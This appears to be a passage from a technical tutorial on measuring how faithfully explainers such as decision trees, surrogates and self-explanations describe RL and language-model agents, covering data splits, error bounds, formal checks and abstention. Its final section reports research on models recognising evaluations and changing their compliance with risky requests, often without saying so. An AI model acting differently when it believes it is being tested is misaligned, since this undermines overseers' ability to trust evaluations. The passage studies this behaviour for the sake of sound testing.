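Perturbation often produces impossible states. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* added random noise to census records with five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. It then counted the records that broke a physical limit, such as a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week. When the noise was independent for each feature, 72.86% of the new records were impossible. The share was about the same, 73.20%, when the noise preserved the correlations between features.

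Zeros in the data explain most of this. Someone with no capital gains or losses has two features at zero, and symmetric noise makes at least one of them negative about three-quarters of the time. Discarding the impossible records would leave mostly records with both a gain and a loss, a combination that is possible but may be unusual. Drawing complete records from similar real people avoids the problem but produces no new records.

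Agents' states have similar constraints. LunarLander's state includes the craft's height and two yes-or-no features for whether each leg touches the ground. If a program adds noise to the height but doesn't change the leg features, it can create a state where the craft is in mid-air with both legs on the ground. The agent will still output an action for that state, but the action may be arbitrary.

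A worst-case objective may worsen this problem. ROPE looks for the change that produces the largest disagreement, and a network's output may well be strangest in states that can't exist. The explainer could then use much of its limited capacity to match arbitrary labels. Restricting $\Delta$ to changes that keep related features consistent would help, but requires someone to know how those features constrain each other.

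*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a second network to use in place of the original model on unfamiliar inputs, in this case graphs whose connections have different weights. It then checks that the two networks agree on ordinary, unweighted graphs. The second network may give more sensible outputs on weighted graphs, but this check can't show that the original would give the same ones. Applied to an agent, the same approach could hide odd behaviour that someone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know about.

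How a researcher perturbs states can also change the explanation. Across 250 census records, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that different perturbation methods changed the explainers' coefficients but had no comparable effect on how well the explainers matched the model on held-out data. Researchers should therefore report how they perturbed the states and check whether the explanation's main claims hold under a different method.

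Finally, perturbation covers only the shifts that the researcher allowed for. In CoinRun, "goes right" and "goes to the coin" clearly conflict only once the agent has passed the coin. If the researcher moves the coin by at most three steps, the coin can end up behind the agent only if the agent was already within three steps of it. Most of the perturbed states would still fit both rules.

The direction of a shift can matter as much as its size. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear explainer to a network that predicts California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. Fidelity stayed stable for homes in the top 10% but fell to 0.289 for those in the bottom 10%. Testing only the high-income homes would have made the explainer look robust. Adding low-income homes to its training data might not have helped much, because the network's behaviour on them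 was too nonlinear for a linear explainer to capture.

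## Testing an explainer for gaps before relying on it

Adding shifted states to the training set helps only with the shifts a researcher thought of, so the finished explainer still needs testing. Most researchers set aside a random share of the labelled states before fitting and measure the explainer's fidelity on those. This test shows whether the explainer has memorised its training states, but it can't reveal a coverage gap, because a kind of state that nobody recorded is missing from both parts of the data.

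### Holding out something new

Suppose a researcher records 100 runs of the Four Rooms robot and sets 20 aside for testing. Every run takes the same route, so the test runs contain the same 16 states as the training runs, and the three-line tree scores 100%. Holding out a region is a harder test. If the researcher holds out the four states in the last room, a simpler tree fits the other 12 by outputting "right" up to column 8 and "up" otherwise. In the last room, this tree matches the robot in two states but outputs "up" in the other two, where the robot turns right towards the goal, so its fidelity in that room is 50%.

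The choice of split can matter just as much with real data. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a program that detects leaks from pressure readings. The data contained three 30-second recordings for each of 15 flow conditions, one with no leak, one with one hole and one with two holes. The program cut each recording into windows of 10 readings, with neighbouring windows sharing nine.

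| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Later readings from the same flow conditions | 93.3% |
| A flow condition missing from the training data | 62.6% |
| The same, with flow speeds withheld from the program | 59.1% |

False alarms rose from 0.0% in the first test to 34.1% in the last. The first test already separated training and test data by time, but that was evidently not enough to reveal the problem. Every other type of classifier the researchers tried also did much worse on unseen conditions. These classifiers predict leaks rather than an agent's actions, but testing an explainer on states from familiar runs can miss the same kind of failure.

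The drop isn't always large. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), a program that recognises people's activities from motion sensors scored 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 when tested on people who weren't in the training data. A researcher can't know in advance how large the drop will be for an explainer, so both kinds of split are worth running.

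*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding what will be new at deployment before choosing the split. It also warns that repeating a split can't correct for dividing the data by the wrong unit. Splitting by episode is enough if deployment will bring more runs of the same kind. The researcher should hold out whole starting conditions if the agent will start in new places, and whole regions if it will enter new areas.

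Even a careful split covers only the states someone collected. Ezaki and colleagues kept all measurements of a state on the same side of the split and also held out whole families of constructed states. All three of their surrogates passed the held-out tests, including the two that later failed the coverage check. The third had a fault that appeared only on states from real group runs. In 30 such states, the language model never chose to stay still, but the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 0.132. The researchers revised the surrogate, which reduced that probability to 0.033, and then tested it on 44 new runs.

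With a simulator, a researcher can also change the environment and query the agent in the changed version. Wibowo and colleagues tested agents in a grid world by changing one thing at a time, such as moving the agent's start from the bottom side to the right side, making the obstacles move one cell per step, or rounding the numbers from which the agent picks its actions. Measuring an explainer's fidelity separately under each change would show which changes the explainer fails under.

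### What zero disagreements can prove

Suppose an explainer matches its agent in every one of $n$ independent test states. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a researcher can rule out any $p$ that would make the chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 states, the limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%. An explainer at that limit would be wrong at least once in about 39% of 500-step runs, if its errors were independent. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million states.

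Errors in uncommon states can affect a large share of runs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) studies an agent that works through cases from a business-process log. One group of states made up 13.4% of decisions but appeared in 69.1% of cases. Someone who wants to predict whole runs therefore needs to know the share of runs in which the explainer and the agent disagree, as well as the share of states.

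The limit also assumes that the states are independent, but steps from the same run rarely are. If the 3,000 states came from 20 runs of 150 steps, with an average correlation of 0.1 within a run, they would count as about 189 independent states, and the limit would be roughly 1.6%. If each run counted as only one independent state, the limit would be 14%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the states were drawn from. A researcher could sample 3,000 states at random from the Four Rooms robot's route and find that the three-line tree agrees with the robot in all of them, even though the tree is wrong in 65 of the grid's 103 cells.

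### Bounding the error in deployment

A researcher who can forecast how often each kind of state will arise can limit how much worse the explainer will do. The delivery robot that moves to a busier building is a useful example because the right answer is known.

| Region | Share in sample | Share in deployment | Explainer's error rate | Deployment share ÷ sample share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridors | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
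| Crowded corridors | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6.25 |
| Blocked doors | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 15 |

Let $p$ be the sampling distribution, $q$ the deployment distribution, and $E_p$ and $E_q$ the explainer's error rates under each. Here $E_p$ is 0.0295, or about 0.03. The total variation distance between the two distributions, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, is 0.35. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from states where the explainer is right to states where it is wrong, so

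$$E_q\le E_p+\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=0.03+0.35=0.38.$$

Alternatively, no region becomes more than 15 times as common, so errors can't become more than 15 times as common either:

$$E_q\le E_p\,\max_s\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}=0.0295\times 15=0.44.$$

The true value is 0.20. Both bounds are loose because they ignore where the errors are. The ratio bound is better when the sampling error is below 2.5%. For example, an explainer with no disagreements in 3,000 independent states has a sampling error of at most 0.1%, so the ratio bound limits its error in the new building to 1.5%, while the distance bound limits it to 35%. But if deployment includes a region that the sample lacks, the ratio is infinite and only the distance bound works.

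Both calculations assume that the agent acts the same way in each state as before, so a faulty sensor or a new version of the agent could invalidate them. They also assume that the mix of states within each region stays the same. If the new building's blocked doors are mostly a kind that was rare in the old one, the three shares understate the real shift.

### Reweighting, and where it fails

A researcher who has recorded where the errors occur can estimate the error rate, rather than only bound it, by multiplying each test state's result by $q(s)/p(s)$ before averaging. Out of 1,000 test states, about 10 would be at blocked doors, and each would count 15 times. The weighted error rate is 0.20, which is correct.

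By a common approximation, the estimate from the 1,000 weighted states is about as precise as one from 240 states drawn directly from deployment. A single extra mismatch at a blocked door would raise the estimate by 1.5 percentage points.

Reweighting fails if the sample contains no blocked doors, because there are no door results to reweight. The corridors alone give an error rate of 0.08, or 0.10 if the program rescales the weights to add up to one, and the output doesn't show that a region is missing. Reporting a range is safer. The corridors contribute 0.08 and the doors could add from 0 to 0.15, so the error rate is between 0.08 and 0.23. Narrowing that range requires labels from blocked doors.

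### Drops that researchers have measured

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent with a graph in which each node is a cluster of similar states and each arrow is an action. The agent steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. Over about 2,000 simulated steps, the graph correctly predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions. Under a 50% attack, in which a hostile policy chose some of the actions in risky states, it predicted 42.8% correctly.

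Shefin and colleagues appear to have built new graphs for each agent they tested, including the attacked one. If so, the drop shows that an attacked agent is harder to summarise, which is also how they interpret it. It would not be evidence of an explainer failing under distribution shift. Three agents with added safety methods scored even lower, between 31.7% and 34.3%. A direct test of a coverage gap would build the graph from normal runs, then score it in the states the attack leads to, using the agent's own choices as labels.

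The housing study in *Faithful to What?* is closer to that test, because it uses the same explainer for every group of homes. Fidelity there is

$$1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference between explainer and network}}{\text{variance of the network's outputs}},$$

so 1 is a perfect match. The explainer, fitted to middle-income homes, scored about 0.65 on those and on the high-income homes, compared with 0.289 on the low-income ones.

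Comparing the two models' accuracy would not have revealed this. The study also measured each model's error against actual house prices. The explainer's typical error was higher than the network's by 0.199 in the middle group and by 0.128 in the bottom group, and lower by 0.086 in the top group. So the explainer looked closer to the network in the bottom group than in the middle one, although its fidelity was far worse there. But the fidelity score divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so it may have fallen partly because predicted prices vary less among low-income homes.

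### Checking a tree in every state

Software can sometimes check a decision tree in every state of interest, which removes the need for a sample. Bastani and colleagues did this with the 31-node tree that VIPER produced for simplified Pong. The tree also kept the ball in play for the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test runs, but by the $3/n$ rule, those runs only put an upper bound of about 6% on the share of games it would lose.

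A state in this game consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. The researchers wrote the game's rules and the tree as linear inequalities. They then used Z3, a program that looks for solutions to such systems, to search for a ball that starts in the top half of the screen and never comes back up, and it found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

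Bastani and colleagues found two fixes. They could lengthen the paddle or add a check at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the problem region. With either fix, the tree provably never loses for the starting positions and ball speeds they had specified. Verifying each fix took less than five seconds.

The proof applies only to the tree. The agent's original network didn't lose in the case that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues say they can't tell whether it loses in others. Checking the network directly is much slower. In Atari Pong, they measured how far a state could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state for a tree, but for a neural network it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and didn't finish within an hour for a fifth state.

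A formal check can still help test an explainer, because each failure it finds in the tree gives a state in which to query the agent. The moment of failure is usually too late to be informative, so *VESPA* (2026), a method for repairing readable policies, traces each violation back through the preceding actions to states where a different choice could still have prevented it. If the agent chooses differently from the tree in those states, the explanation is faulty, but if it makes the same choice, the fault may be in the agent.

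### Searching for disagreements

When a formal check isn't possible, a researcher can search for disagreements directly instead of relying on random states. *STACHE* (2025) starts from one state and finds the nearest state in which the agent's action changes. A researcher can run the same search on the explainer and compare the results. In cell (4,3), the Four Rooms robot goes right, and the three-line tree correctly predicts this. The robot's nearest change is one cell away, at (4,4), where it goes down. The tree's nearest change is five cells away, at (9,3), so the tree makes the robot's choice at (4,3) look far more stable than it is.

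*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) treats the search for gaps as a game. An adversary with a limited number of queries interacts with either a model or its copy and guesses which one it is. The adversary's advantage is the distance between its chance of being right and one half, so 0 means it does no better than chance and 0.5 means it is always right. For the robot and the tree, a single query at (4,4) gives an advantage of 0.5. If a weak adversary fails, that is little evidence that the copy matches the model.

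A search for errors can't replace a random sample. Finding 50 disagreements in 200 queries doesn't show that the explainer is wrong 25% of the time, because the search targets queries likely to expose errors. For the same reason, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to a search that finds no disagreements.

Some disagreements also matter more than others. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which converts agents into logic programs, proves that the total reward a copy loses depends on how much each disagreement lowers the reward, as well as on the number of disagreements. Ranking disagreements by lost reward is a good way to decide which to investigate first. But someone who wants to predict the agent should still count the ones that barely lower the reward, because each is a wrong prediction.

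### Letting the explainer abstain

After testing, there are usually still some regions where the explainer does poorly or hasn't been checked. One option is to let it give no answer in those regions. The table shows what this would do for the delivery robot in the busier building.

| Where the explainer answers | Share of states answered | Fidelity in those states |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100% | 0.80 |
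| Empty and crowded corridors | 85% | 0.90 |
| Empty corridors only | 60% | 0.99 |

Recognising which states to skip is difficult. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which skips cases where a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, which skips cases unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection alone would miss the upper-left room, where the three-line tree has no data. Each of the tree's branches contained only one action in training, so the tree would appear completely certain there. Novelty rejection would flag the room.

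Novelty rejection can fail too. Ezaki and colleagues examined 1,430 states of the kind their agents produce in groups, using one of the two surrogates with poor coverage. Every state exactly matched a training state on the surrogate's inputs, so a rule based on distance would have flagged none of them. They also checked how the language model had responded in the 16 most similar training cases. For 64.4% of the states, those responses were too inconsistent to rely on. For another 30.3%, the model had mostly moved in the similar cases but tended to stay still in the new state. Only the remaining 5.3% passed both checks.

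*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) trains a separate model to decide when to abstain, using automatic measures and people's ratings of explanations. It points out that the predictions a model is unsure of aren't necessarily the ones with poor explanations. A researcher who uses the agent's uncertainty to decide when to abstain could therefore keep bad explanations of confident decisions.

An abstention rule needs its own test because a model can still be wrong when it doesn't abstain. The agent in *The Stochastic Gap* hands uncertain decisions to a person. At one setting, 42.3% of cases needed no handover, but only 16.1% finished with neither a handover nor a mistake. Letting the agent act under greater uncertainty cut the average number of handovers from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases completed safely fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. An explainer can be tested similarly by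 measuring its fidelity in the states it does explain, in regions held out from training. It also helps to record how often the explainer abstains, because a rise from 5% of states in testing to 20% in use probably means the distribution has shifted.

### What a fidelity report should state

A single figure such as "97% fidelity" leaves out most of what a user needs, and for the delivery robot a short table would be much more useful. Suppose the researcher tested 1,000 independent states, and the building has a loading dock that the robot has never entered.

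| Region | Share expected in deployment | Matches | Fidelity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridors | 60% | 941 of 950 | 99% | 98–100% |
| Crowded corridors | 25% | 28 of 40 | 70% | 53–83% |
| Blocked doors | 15% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| Loading dock | 0% | None tested | Unknown | 0–100% |

The report should also state:

- **The measure.** Readers need to know what counts as a match. As Cheng and colleagues note, researchers often measure fidelity differently, by removing the features or states an explanation marks as critical and checking how much the agent's performance falls.
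- **The agent.** This includes its version, the date of the labels and how often it took its most common action. A perfect match means little for an agent that repeats one action, like one that Qian and colleagues studied.
- **The test states.** The report should explain how the researcher drew them, how many separate runs they came from and what the split held out.
- **The forecast.** The expected shares should come with their source, and the reweighted fidelity should appear beside the unweighted one. Here, those figures are about 80% and 97%.
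- **Shifts and abstentions.** The report should list the changes to the environment that the researcher tested, with a score for each, and the share of states in which the explainer gave no answer.

The loading dock doesn't affect the reweighted figure because its weight in the forecast is zero. If the owners later decide to send the robot there, they will need new labels first.

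## When the explainer or the agent is a language model

The delivery robot's building has only a handful of regions, so a researcher can test the explainer in each one. A language-model agent's state is a text containing its instructions, the user's request, and every tool call and result so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so a uniform sample would be useless. A researcher also can't make a complete list of regions to test.

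*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that controls how much of the history goes into each prompt and whether the model writes a plan before acting. Two harnesses can turn the same history into different prompts, so an explainer fitted to a model in one harness may be wrong about the same model in another.

### Benchmark runs as a sample

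Researchers mostly take their states from recorded runs, and most public recordings come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. Another language model sorted each step into kinds of behaviour, such as planning or executing, and a program measured the agents' choice of words. The researchers derived six traits from these labels. The most "planful" models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K3, state what they will do next at almost every step. A trait describes a tendency across many runs, so it can't predict a particular action. The labels are also noisy. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

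The tasks in Zhao and colleagues' runs were written for tests, although the researchers call the runs "real-world" and "in-the-wild". They narrowed the sample further by dropping about 43,000 runs for being too short, as well as runs with several agents or branching histories. They then kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, balancing successes and failures where they could. About 51% of the final sample comes from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a command line. The sample therefore can't show how often a behaviour arises in use, and it contains no quick requests from ordinary users. The researchers also checked whether the traits still held when they left out each of the 12 task types in turn. This is a sensible test for new benchmark tasks, but it doesn't show whether the traits hold in ordinary use, because the omitted tasks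 also came from benchmarks.

### An automaton for one agent

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, built a more detailed explainer of one agent, which looks for security weaknesses in test machines. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the machine's responses into categories. A learning algorithm then merged points in the runs that led to similar futures. The result for each machine is a Markov chain, a diagram of situations connected by arrows that are labeled with probabilities.

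One chain showed that when the agent found a permission it could exploit, it used the permission immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. A single log wouldn't show this. Every observed path in the same chain eventually led to success, but by the rule for zero disagreements in the previous section, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that machine.

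The arrows' probabilities also depend on both the agent's choices and the machine's responses. Suppose the agent opens a certain file half the time. The arrow to "found something useful" has a probability of 50% on a machine where the file always contains something useful, and zero on a machine where the file is empty, although the agent's policy is the same. A chain learned on one machine therefore poorly predicts what will happen on another.

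Making the chains readable removes more information. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one chain from 41 situations to seven by keeping only the most likely arrows and merging situations that formed loops. They note that one merged group contained a step important to success, which a reader could miss.

The chains still contain useful information. A much smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. But those runs used the same 12 machines. The sample includes no real networks, no runs longer than 20 turns and no other kinds of work, such as web browsing or programming.

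### Maps drawn from shared histories

Fujikawa and colleagues describe agents by comparing them with one another. They took 500 runs that two models had recorded in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For each of the 10,388 steps, they calculated the probability that each of 100 models would give to the recorded action, whether or not that model had produced the run. They then mapped the models so that those with similar probabilities sit close together. Researchers can add a new model to the map without recording its own runs, but they need access to its probabilities, so the study covers only models whose weights are public.

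The histories in the map come from the reference runs, whereas a real difference in behaviour depends on the histories each agent produces. Let $\pi_i(a\mid h)$ be the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ after history $h$. The difference between agents $i$ and $j$ in use is

$$K_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_i\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid h_t)\bigr),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the average is over agent $i$'s own runs. Let $\lambda$ be the largest total variation distance between either agent's runs and the reference runs, $T_{\max}$ the longest possible run, and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between the logarithms of the two agents' probabilities for any action. Using the wrong histories can add an error of up to $\tfrac12\lambda T_{\max}\varepsilon^2$. Since $K_{ij}$ can't exceed $\tfrac12 T_{\max}\varepsilon^2$,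 the guarantee is empty when $\lambda=1$, meaning that the agents' own runs have nothing in common with the reference runs.

The map ranks differences well. For eight models that the researchers ran, the rank correlation between map distance and measured difference was 0.95, although the map overestimated the differences by a median factor of 7.5. It also predicted success rates on new ALFWorld tasks with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the correlation was 0.28 for the same method and 0.64 for predictions from model size.

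Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the map can't measure differences between models in situations that never occur in the reference runs. Two models with identical probabilities at all 10,388 steps would share a point on the map, even if one deletes files after an error message that never appears in a household game.

### From a decision path to a sentence

A language model can also be part of the explainer, turning a readable model's output into ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated rescue appeared earlier, do this in three steps:

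1. Fit a decision tree to the agent, using DAgger to choose the states.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and write down each check along the path.
3. Give a language model this path, the agent's action, a description of the environment and some worked examples, and ask it to explain the action.

The rescue agents followed rules that the researchers had written, so an expert could mark each explanation right or wrong. The hardest cases were states in which an agent that explores first and one that clears rubble first would make the same move. For the exploring agent, GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy in 90% of these states when GPT-4 was given the tree's path. When it was given examples of the agent's states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, none of its explanations named the right strategy, because they described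 the agent as clearing rubble. Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, so the true rate behind the 90% could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even with the path, the explanations identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of these states.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 university students to predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with a path-based explanation as with none, and about 14 times as high as with an explanation based on examples. These ratios suggest that students predicted less accurately with example-based explanations than with none. Yet the students showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations, and they couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. In interviews, some said an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be valid for another.

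That makes gaps in the tree's data especially hard to notice. For example, when the Four Rooms robot slides to cell (4,4), the three-line tree outputs "right", but the robot steps down. The path has one check, "column ≤ 8", so a language model might write, "The robot is still on the left side of the building, so it is moving right, towards the goal." The sentence reads well and describes the path accurately, so comparing the two would reveal no invented facts. A reader cannot know that the tree had no training data from that cell.

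A program could catch this error by comparing the tree's output with the robot's action before requesting an explanation. It wouldn't catch cases where the tree predicts the correct action for the wrong reason. At (4,3), the tree correctly predicts that the robot will go right, but the robot does so because it is level with the doorway, which the tree doesn't test. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't include how many training states followed the same path or how similar they were to the current one. Recording both would let the explainer abstain when it has too few similar training states, which seems safer than relying on a language model to express appropriate doubt.

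### Training a model to explain itself

Simply asking a model about itself works poorly. In the benchmark study by Zhao and colleagues, models' answers to personality questionnaires were almost unrelated to the traits they showed in their runs, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model, all with known answers.

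| Question | What they sampled | How they made the labels |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this internal feature? | Features that another tool had extracted from the target's activity | An automated method described the text that activates each feature |
| What happens if part of the internal activity is replaced? | Pairs of factual sentences, such as ones about Paris and Rome | They copied activity from one sentence to the other and recorded the output |
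| What happens if a hint is removed? | Multiple-choice exam questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: A" | They ran the target with and without the hint |

The hint labels are closest to those in earlier sections, because they come from querying the target in two related states. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, gave exactly the right answer about hints 83.4% of the time. The rate was 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same labels, and 8.9% for Qwen without this training. The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them, so these figures don't apply to a deployment with a different mix.

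The feature experiments also show that testing an explainer only on familiar data can miss a weakness. The researchers trained explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B, then asked them to describe two unfamiliar kinds of internal activity. The scores below are correlations, multiplied by 100, between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features of the familiar kind | Whole activity on web text | Difference between two sentences |
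|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On familiar features, Qwen looks almost as good as Llama. On unfamiliar activity, it does worse than copying the nearest training example.

A model also needs less data to explain itself than a different model needs to explain it. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. This is probably because a copy of the target already represents information in the same way, whereas a different model must first learn to translate it. A much larger Llama model scored 12.6 on whole activity when its translation layer started from random values, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained that layer to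 line up the two models' activity. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target itself, so the advantage seems to come from similarity to the target rather than from being the same model.

None of these samples includes an agent partway through a task, with a history of tool calls. Li, Guo and colleagues also warn that people must check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

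### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can change how it answers ordinary questions, so its training labels may soon describe an older version of it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour, then tested whether its explanations matched that behaviour or its new behaviour. Some of its ordinary answers changed despite a penalty for changing them. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The label would still describe the answer as changing when the hint is removed, which is true only of the original model.

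When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

The labels can't be too far from the current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with random wrong answers throughout training, the effect appeared with 70% correct labels and collapsed with 60%. That threshold isn't universal. Labels from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases, yet a Qwen trained on them still explained itself better than it explained either original model, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may be more harmful than another model's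 consistent ones.

The model could also explain behaviour it learned without explanations. While it learned to explain exam hints, the researchers also trained it to answer nonsense questions, and it correctly explained 90.5% of those answers. This is an advantage over a decision tree, which keeps describing the old agent until someone refits it. However, each trained model handled a single type of cue, and the question always pointed to the cue. An agent's action after 50 tool calls may depend on something that nobody thought to ask about.

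The form of the explanation also affects how well training carries over to new tasks. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) compared three forms: naming the most important word in a text, blanking it out, and rewriting the text so that the model's own answer would change. To make the labels, the researchers hid each word in turn and picked the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's answer. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the answer.

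After training on the sentiment of social-media posts, the larger model's score for naming words rose from 0.140 to 0.255 on new posts. It also rose on other tasks, by 0.072 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 0.044 for sorting news by topic. Scores for blanking out and rewriting didn't reliably improve on tasks outside the training data. Even for naming words, about three-quarters of the trained model's explanations failed the test, partly because an answer often depends on several words, so removing one doesn't change it. The labels themselves passed only about 30% of the time.

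### When the agent recognises a test

Benchmark tasks, exam questions and practice machines may also look like tests to the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. For random pairs of one evaluation transcript and one real-use transcript, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish evaluation prompts from real-use prompts.

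Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model acts. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how often Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety dataset. When its written reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. To test whether such remarks affect compliance, the researchers inserted them into the model's reasoning in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

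Test states are therefore a biased sample even when their tasks look realistic to people. Suppose an agent carries out a certain risky request 30% of the time when it takes the situation for a test and 60% of the time otherwise. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. Its rates of compliance are then

$$0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.6=0.36\quad\text{in tests},\qquad 0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.6=0.57\quad\text{in use}.$$

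An explainer that reproduced the test labels perfectly would be 21 points too low in deployment, and recording more benchmark runs would only make the wrong figure more precise. The signs of a test hardly vary in the sample, like the coin's position in CoinRun's training levels, so the explainer can't learn what the agent does when those signs are absent.

Discarding runs in which the agent mentions a test removes few of the runs in which it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. If its later answers reflect what it noticed at the time, discarding those cases would lower the share of recognised tests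 only to about 44%. Applying the same correction to every model is unlikely to work either, because the paper reports that the effect of recognising a test varies in size and direction between models.

A better approach is to draw some states from real conversations, with users' permission, and report fidelity on them separately. The model that wrote those conversations matters. In *EvalDetectBench*, transcripts by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging, and replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own didn't remove the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore recommend real transcripts from the same family of models. Before a new agent's release, its predecessors' conversations are the closest available substitute.
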